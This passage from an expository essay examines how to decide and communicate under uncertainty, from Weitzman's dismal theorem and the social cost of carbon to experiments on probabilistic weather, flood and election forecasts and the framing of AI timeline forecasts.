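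The result depends on how fast damage grows compared with how fast probability falls. Suppose each new cutoff adds events a tenth as likely as those added by the previous one. If the new events are three times as damaging, each cutoff adds 30% as much expected damage as the one before, and the total approaches about 1.4 times the first amount. If they are ten times as damaging, each cutoff adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

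Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that climate change may be a problem of the second kind. His result is usually known as the dismal theorem, and Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, builds up to it roughly as follows:

1. Let C be people's consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's consumption equal to 1. Let y be the logarithm of C. A catastrophe is a very large negative y.
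2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard formula, it is worth C^(−η), which is the same as e^(−ηy). The number η is positive and measures how much people dislike risk. As C falls towards zero, this value rises without limit.
3. If y follows a normal curve with a known standard deviation, the average of e^(−ηy) is finite, because the normal curve falls faster than the exponential rises.
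4. Nobody knows the standard deviation. People have to estimate it from limited evidence, and then average over all the values it might have, including large ones. This turns the normal curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tail falls only as fast as a power of y.
5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average of e^(−ηy) is infinite.

Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. More evidence doesn't remove the problem, because step 4 holds for any finite number of observations. Weitzman instead limits the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value. He thinks society should treat climate policy more like insurance against catastrophe.

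To show that the tail could matter in practice, he combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added an allowance for gases that warming would release. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look high today. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming, not counting most of the gases that warming would release. The theorem doesn't depend on these percentages.

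### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus disputes two of the theorem's assumptions. One is step 2, where the value of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If that were right, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People accept small risks of death every day, so he thinks it is more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman concedes much of this by using a limit of his own, although he leaves open how large it should be.

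The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the model, the probability of very low consumption falls as a power of consumption, C^k, and the infinity appears only if η is at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even at k = 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers more risk aversion than people normally show. These data can't settle whether the tail is fat enough, because countries that collapsed in that period could still trade with an intact outside world and receive aid from it, and no historical record includes a disaster that ended civilisation.

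He also uses Antarctic ice cores to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that even with a limit on temperature, nobody knows how much damage such heat would do, so the loss is still practically unlimited.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a decision-maker is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't affect a choice if the loss is the same whatever people do. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice between asteroid policies, just as a flood that overtops the barrier doesn't affect the town's choice. Weitzman's calculation values an extra unit of consumption that would arrive for certain, even in a ruined world, and few real policies can provide that. But cutting emissions does make extreme warming less likely, so the tail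 still affects the choice between climate policies, depending on how much of it each policy can remove.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Governments usually account for climate damage using the social cost of carbon, the total harm in today's money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO₂* (Rennert et al., 2022) estimated it by running a model thousands of times with different assumptions about population, economic growth, the climate and damages. The mean was $185 a tonne, and the middle 90% of results ran from $44 to $413.

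The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. A lognormal curve fitted to the two ends of that range has a median of about $135, so the true median is probably well below $185. If a factory could avoid a tonne of emissions for $160, doing so would, in most of the model's runs, cost more than the damage it prevented. It would still be worthwhile, because the damage from a single factory grows linearly with its emissions, which makes the $185 mean the right number to use.

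The tail in this model is much thinner than Weitzman's. The model includes damage to health, farming, energy use and coasts, but not the collapse of civilisation. The discount rate sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Raising it from 2% to 3% a year cuts the mean from $185 to $80.

Some later estimates are higher. Moore and colleagues (2024) combined published studies with a survey of experts and got a mean of $283, with half of the distribution between $97 and $369. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, who studied how global temperature affects economic growth, put the figure above $1,000. The choice of method can therefore affect the estimate more than the spread within any one model does.

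In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central estimate of $190 per metric ton of carbon dioxide, up from an interim $51. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's figures, and in May his budget office told agencies not to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. An agency that follows this instruction values the damage at zero, a point estimate below nearly all of Rennert's results.

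### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

The third check can show that almost the whole case for an action rests on one extremely unlikely outcome. Philosophers disagree about what to do then. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later adapted. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance the man gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

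One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a version of this argument in 2011, using the same kind of correction as Smith and Winkler. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claim has a standard deviation equal to the claim itself. A claim of V then has a corrected value of V/(1 + V²). That is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. But this reply relies on the normal curve. If the prior has a fat enough tail, larger promises strengthen his case again, and we have very little evidence about the shape of the tail that far out.

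In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the problem arises even without a mugger and when the odds are known. A dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. She can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, and each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent. But after 50,000 swaps, she will almost certainly die that night, and has a chance of only about 1 in 5 × 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

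Each of her three possible responses has an unattractive consequence. She can make every swap, which is reckless. She can refuse at some point, but she then turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny drop in her chance of winning. Or she can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the condition that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

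Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In one of his cases, a donor can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating an astronomical number of happy lives. He argues that the research is the better choice if that number is large enough. He defends this by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Under some modest assumptions, people who refuse such gambles must let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The main objections are that his conclusion is very hard to believe and that following expected value doesn't always give an answer. When payoffs have no upper limit, some gambles have infinite expected value, and the rule can't rank those gambles against each other.

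Others propose ignoring any probability below a threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A single vote in a close state in an American presidential election has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive, which is small enough to ignore by Buffon's threshold but not by Monton's.

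The main objection to thresholds is that the answer depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose a product exposes each of a million customers to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death. Under Buffon's threshold, the manufacturer could ignore the risk to each customer, and so ignore all of them, although it should expect 20 deaths. If it considered the customers together, it couldn't ignore the risk, because at least one death is practically certain. Defenders can require grouping the possibilities before applying the threshold, but they then need a grouping rule that doesn't itself look arbitrary.

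### When the probabilities are in doubt

All three checks assume that people can put rough probabilities on the scenarios. Sometimes they can't, or can't agree, a situation analysts call deep uncertainty. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) gives an example from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Two statistical models, fitted to the same study of exposed workers, estimated the dose that changes cancer risk by one percentage point. One gave 1.38 nanograms per kilogram of body weight and the other 18.6. Disagreement over which model to use delayed the official assessment for years.

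Two old rules for such cases use no probabilities. Maximin picks the action whose worst result is best. Minimax regret compares each action with the best available action in each scenario, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The flood town's choice illustrates both rules.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of road repair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
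| Payoff of the barrier | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Regret of road repair | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Regret of the barrier | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Maximin recommends the roads, because their worst outcome is 2 and the barrier's is 0. Minimax regret recommends the barrier, because its largest regret is 2 and the roads' is 48. Expected value also recommends the barrier if a severe season has a 10% chance. At 1%, the barrier's expected value is only 0.5, so the town should repair its roads. Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities, so minimax regret would recommend the barrier even if the chance were one in a billion, and maximin would recommend the roads even if it were 90%.

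The best argument for minimax regret is that it comes with a guarantee. A council that builds the barrier will never end up more than 2 units worse off than it could have been, and no mistake about the river can change that. A council that relies on expected value has no such protection if its probabilities are wrong. (This formal regret is different from the fear of looking foolish that Ord described to Wiblin.)

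But the guarantee lowers the average result by 1.5 units a season if the chance is really 1%, and the recommendation depends on which scenarios and actions someone chose to list. Suppose the town could also spend the money on a riverside fair, worth 60 in a mild season, nothing in a moderate one and −50 in a severe one. The fair has a maximum regret of 100, so the council won't choose it. Listing it still raises the regret of the other two options in a mild season, to 58 for the roads and 60 for the barrier, so minimax regret now favours the roads. If the council ranked the options by expected value instead, adding the fair would not change the order of the other two.

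### Looking for robust plans

Scenario planning is a less mechanical approach in which planners describe several quite different futures, usually without probabilities, and ask how they would respond to each. This can reveal possibilities that a forecast based on past data would miss. The Institute of Medicine notes that when the US Army Corps of Engineers designed the flood defences of New Orleans, it expected a Category 4 hurricane only once in 100 years, although two hurricanes of Category 3 or higher had struck nearby in the previous 20 years.

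Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, does something similar with computers. The analysts

1. collect plans that people are seriously considering;
2. simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures;
3. find out what the futures where a plan does badly have in common;
4. change the plan to deal with those futures, for example by adding a step that people take only if a warning sign appears;
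5. show decision-makers what the changes cost in the other futures.

The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose the town has the option of repairing only its busiest roads and building a lower barrier. This combined plan is worth 1.5 in a mild or moderate season and 30 in a severe one. One adviser puts the chance of a severe season at 2% and the other at 18%.

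| Expected value | If the chance is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full barrier | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixed plan | 2.07 | 4.35 | 6.63 |

The first adviser thinks the mixed plan is the best of the three, and the second thinks it is far better than repairing the roads. They can agree to replace road repair with it while still disagreeing about the river. Such agreement is the strongest case for robust methods, because an expected-value analysis starts from somebody's probabilities, and people who reject those probabilities have no reason to accept its conclusion. The search for weak points may also produce a plan nobody had thought of, which a more careful calculation with the original two options could not do.

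A defender of expected value would reply that the council still has to choose between the mixed plan and the full barrier. If it trusts both advisers equally, it should use 10% and build the full barrier, which is worth 0.65 more. The mixed plan has the highest expected value only if the chance is between about 1.8% and 7%, so a council that chooses it is acting as though it believed the chance was in that range. Simulations can also rely on unstated probabilities. If analysts recommend the plan that does well in the largest share of 1,000 simulated futures, they are treating each future as equally likely, and they could change the answer by simulating more futures with severe floods.

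Analysts using robust decision making can answer much of this objection by reporting the break-even values. They can tell the council that the mixed plan is best between 1.8% and 7%, and let each member judge whether the river is in that range. The Institute of Medicine suggests that using both traditional and robust analysis may work in some cases. It also warns that robust plans tend to be cautious, because they must do tolerably well in the worst scenario considered, and that sometimes no available plan does reasonably well in most futures. The council would then need some view of how likely those futures are to decide sensibly which ones to leave itself exposed to.

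## Whether people decide better when given a distribution

The calculations so far assume that people know what to do with a distribution. In practice, they may ignore it, misread it or lose confidence in whoever produced it. Researchers have tested this mainly with weather forecasts, because they can easily set a cost for taking precautions and a penalty for being unprepared when bad weather comes.

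### Salting the roads

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) asked 51 students to run an imaginary company that salts roads. Each night, the students saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. They played three months of 30 nights and were paid in real money for one of those months.

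One group saw only the point forecast, though they knew its average error was about 2°F. The second group also saw a range for each night that had a two-thirds chance of containing the temperature. The third group saw the probability of freezing as well. The first group's choices had an expected profit of 14,180 tokens a month, compared with 15,590 for the second group and 15,840 for the third. The groups with ranges did about a tenth better and took less risk. Adding the probability of freezing made no statistically significant difference.

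The groups' actual earnings were almost the same, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. All the students faced the same weather, which happened to suit the first group's choices, so judging by earnings alone would have made the ranges look useless.

The gain in expected profit was modest, perhaps because a simple rule already works well in this game. A student who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have made the best choice on 24 nights in the first month, 28 in the second and 27 in the third, so the ranges could help only on the few remaining nights.

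*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes larger versions of the game, which LeClerc and the psychologist Susan Joslyn also published in 2012. In the first, 304 students played for 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was always $6,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. The forecasts were fairly accurate for half the game, and their errors were twice as large for the other half. The table covers the 150 students in the analysis who had the accurate forecasts first.

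| What the students saw | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when it was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and "a 20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
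| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Both ways of giving the probability reduced the average loss by about a third, and the students trusted those forecasts more. The probabilities helped students tell risky nights from safe ones, but most still didn't know at what probability they should salt the roads. Students who saw percentages were the most likely to leave the roads unsalted when the risk was just high enough to justify salting. Those who described using a percentage cutoff put it at about 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw probabilities mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty.

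The advice to salt whenever the chance reached 17% was correct, but it didn't significantly improve students' choices. LeClerc explained the advice to some of another 169 students, using either the arithmetic or the long-run benefit. Neither explanation improved their expected results or their trust. In a third experiment, with 178 students, combining the advice with probabilities worked better than giving the temperature alone. But the combination was no better than probabilities without advice, according to a conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*.

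The benefit of probabilities also depended on how accurate the first forecasts the students saw were. Among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved.

### The flood-gate game

People who work with forecasts professionally may use them differently from students. Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, tested 98 people with a game at a conference session on flood forecasting. The players controlled a gate that could divert a river onto farmland. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers. If they kept it closed and the river rose above 3.9 metres, the town flooded and they paid 7,000 tokens.

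The players first had six rounds with a forecast level, an error band and a probability of flooding. They then played the same six cases in a different order, with only the forecast level in the first four rounds. The table shows how often they opened the gate in those four cases.

| Forecast level | Chance of a flood | Opened the gate with full information | Opened the gate with the level only |
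|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 44% | 10% |

Players who saw only the forecast level were most likely to open the gate when a flood was least likely. The forecast of 3.81 metres was close to the danger level but very precise, while the one of 3.52 metres was much less certain. Players couldn't tell from the level alone how certain each forecast was.

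Under the cost-loss rule, a player should open the gate when the chance of a flood is above 2,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 29%. A player following the rule would keep it closed in the four cases in the table and open it in the other two, where the chances were 48% and 53%. With full information, 36 of the 98 players made exactly these six choices, and the majority chose the same way in each case. These choices have an expected cost of about 8,600 tokens, compared with about 11,100 for the majority's choices in the second game.

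On average, players finished the second game with 3,000 fewer tokens than in the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. But everyone played the games in the same order, and the second began with a flood that 86 players failed to prevent. In the next round, 72 of those 86 opened the gate, so the flood probably made them more cautious. The flood can't explain the whole pattern, because only 10% opened the gate in the round after that, when the forecast was 3.52 metres.

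Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) reports similar results from a game with 80 hydrologists. They made better choices and had lower costs when they had probabilities, and were more cautious without them. They again played the version without uncertainty bands second, so this game has the same weakness.

Other researchers have calculated the economic value of ensemble forecasts, which come from running a weather or river model many times with slightly different assumptions. Ramos and colleagues cite several of these studies on floods, river flows and hydroelectric reservoirs, and conclude that ensemble forecasts can bring larger benefits than single forecasts. However, the calculations assume that users make simple, optimal decisions. In LeClerc's game, a road manager who ignores a 25% chance of freezing loses $1,500 on average, while salting costs $1,000.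 If real users make mistakes like this, they will get only part of the calculated benefit.

### What election odds do to voters

Election forecasts used to report mainly the share of the vote each candidate would get. Many now also give each candidate's chance of winning, which is also a percentage but means something very different. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people understand the two numbers.

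In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race in which they were meant to favour candidate A. Some saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The table gives the average answers when A's expected share was 55%, which the researchers treated as equivalent to an 87% chance of winning.

| | People who saw "55% of the vote" | People who saw "87% chance of winning" |
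|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote they expected A to get | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Chance they gave A of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a large margin of victory. Across all versions of the race, 8.6% of those who saw only this number put A's share of the vote within a point of it. They were also more certain who would win, by 7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers present this extra certainty as a problem, but the correct answer to the question about who would win was 87%. People who saw the vote share were 27 points too low, compared with 17 points for those who saw the chance of winning. So the chance of winning gave people a worse idea of the margin but a better idea of who was likely to win.

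The second experiment was a voting game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, a player could pay $1 to vote for their team. The player then gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both partly random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect.

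Voting less wasn't a mistake for most of these players, though lower turnout may be bad for democracy. Winning instead of losing was worth $4 to each of them, so a vote was worth $1 only if it had at least a 25% chance of deciding the result. A chance that high is very unlikely in all but the smallest groups, so players who stayed at home usually saved money. In a real election, too, a vote is less likely to matter in a one-sided race. If uncertainty about the candidates' support is the same, a tie is about half as likely when one candidate has an 87% chance of winning as when the race is even.

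Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have helped decide the 2016 presidential election. Many gave Hillary Clinton a better than 90% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by only 0.2 percentage points. Their suggestion requires that forecasts kept more of her supporters at home than Donald Trump's. Some evidence supports this, since forecasts appeared more often in media with liberal audiences and had a larger effect on certainty when people's preferred candidate was ahead. But in the voting game, the researchers found no sign that a likely win discouraged people from voting more than a likely loss did. They also didn't measure whether forecasts kept anyone from voting in a real election.

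Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, blamed journalists for much of the overconfidence in 2016, because they treated a probable Clinton victory as certain. His site had given Trump a 29% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues say many other forecasters were too confident because they didn't fully allow for errors in the polls. Some of the harm may therefore have come from bad probabilities, and would have happened even if voters had understood them perfectly.

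### Grand Forks in 1997

People can also misread a single number. The best-known case is the Grand Forks flood, which Savage uses as an example of planning around an average. The National Weather Service forecast about two months ahead that the river would reach 49 feet, and the city prepared levees that could hold back about 51 feet. The river reached just over 54 feet, and most of the city's residents had to leave their homes.

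Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studied the flood, found that some people took the forecast to mean the river would reach almost exactly 49 feet, while others thought it couldn't go any higher. In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver used the errors of past forecasts to estimate that the river had about a 35% chance of overtopping the levees. With $2 billion of damage at stake, the expected loss was $700 million. If there was time to build higher levees and they would have prevented all the damage, they would have been worth building for less than $700 million.

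Many residents blamed the Weather Service, but Pielke concluded that the responsibility was shared. Forecasters needed to explain how far off their forecast could be. Local officials needed to decide how much risk the city should accept, and a forecaster who gives only one number makes part of that decision for them.

Silver reports that the forecasters withheld the margin of error because they feared the public would lose confidence in them. This fear seems exaggerated, at least for numerical ranges. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust only slightly. Saying vaguely that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. These experiments used estimates of present facts, and people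 may react differently to forecasts. LeClerc's students, who saw forecasts turn out wrong, trusted the ones with probabilities more.

### When a forecast names a year

Forecasts of transformative AI have a similar problem. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that academics who name a year may hope people will understand it as a median, but most people hear a deadline and feel entitled to complain if the year passes and nothing has happened. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five, although Kokotajlo's 80% interval was far wider.

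Ord's larger worry is that when a named year passes without the event happening, people will dismiss whoever mentioned that year and perhaps everyone who holds similar views. He expects this to happen to some extent with *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate one important possibility, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

He has no experiment to support this, but an example illustrates the danger. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive by then. That should lower our confidence in the forecaster only slightly, because something with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. If people remember only "2027", they will think the forecaster was wrong and may take a warning about 2029 less seriously.

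A distribution can be misused too. Ord suspects that many government ministers who hear that experts are uncertain will choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it might not.

### In defence of one number

A single number is easy to remember, repeat and check, and people can build a schedule around it. Everyone in Grand Forks could see that the forecast of 49 feet was off by about 5 feet, but we would need many similar forecasts, not just one flood, to check whether 35% was the right probability.

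Extra detail may also burden people who have to act. LeClerc quotes an Army Corps of Engineers general, Michael Walsh, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that "we need less data and more decision-level information." Green, Kabir and colleagues (2017), in *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts*, accept that probabilistic flood forecasts have advantages, such as allowing earlier action, but warn that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

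The experiments give this view partial support. One number and a sensible margin would have produced the best choice on most nights in Roulston's game. But a simpler message doesn't guarantee a better response. Telling LeClerc's students exactly what to do helped them little, and people often ignore such instructions even when much more is at stake. LeClerc reports that 40% of residents ordered to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008 stayed.

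Forecasters can often give a single number and still report the chance of other outcomes. A road manager might hear "35°F, with a 20% chance of freezing" and remember whichever part she needs. All of LeClerc's formats included the temperature, so his results are evidence for adding a probability to the temperature, but not for replacing the temperature with a probability.

### Ways to report uncertainty

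One option is a range with its probability, such as "33 to 37°F, with a two-thirds chance of being right". The second group in Roulston's experiment had this information and did almost as well as the group that also had the chance of freezing. In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty in 5-day site-specific temperature forecasts*, students earned a small reward for choosing which of two temperature events was more likely. Ramos and colleagues report that ranges helped them choose better. A range suits a forecast with many users, because the forecaster doesn't need to know which temperature matters to each of them. However, some people will ignore it. In Westwood's first experiment, adding a 2-point margin of error to the vote share made no difference to people's answers.

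If the forecaster knows which threshold matters, it is usually clearer to give the chance of crossing it. The strongest evidence for this is LeClerc's first experiment, where results were similar whether the chance was given as a percentage or as "20 out of 100 days like this". In Grand Forks, "a 35% chance that the river will overtop the levees" would have been much harder to misread than "49 feet". But people may still need help deciding what chance is high enough to act on, as the students' 31% cutoff shows.

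For rare disasters, forecasters can say how much more likely the event is than usual. According to a summary of related research on Grantome, a database of research grants, this tends to make people take precautions whenever the odds are raised. That could help people who would otherwise ignore a 2% chance of a hurricane, but it could also lead them to overreact, because a risk ten times higher than usual may still be tiny.

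The last option is to describe a few scenarios and give each a probability. None of these experiments tested this format, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. It seems most useful when the scenarios call for different preparations, as in the flood town, or when the distribution is too wide for one range to be informative. Ord, for example, divided Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential terms, which a reader would find hard to mistake for a prediction of 2030. The response to *AI 2027* suggests that the probabilities and alternatives need to be as prominent as the most vivid scenario, because journalists may report only that scenario.
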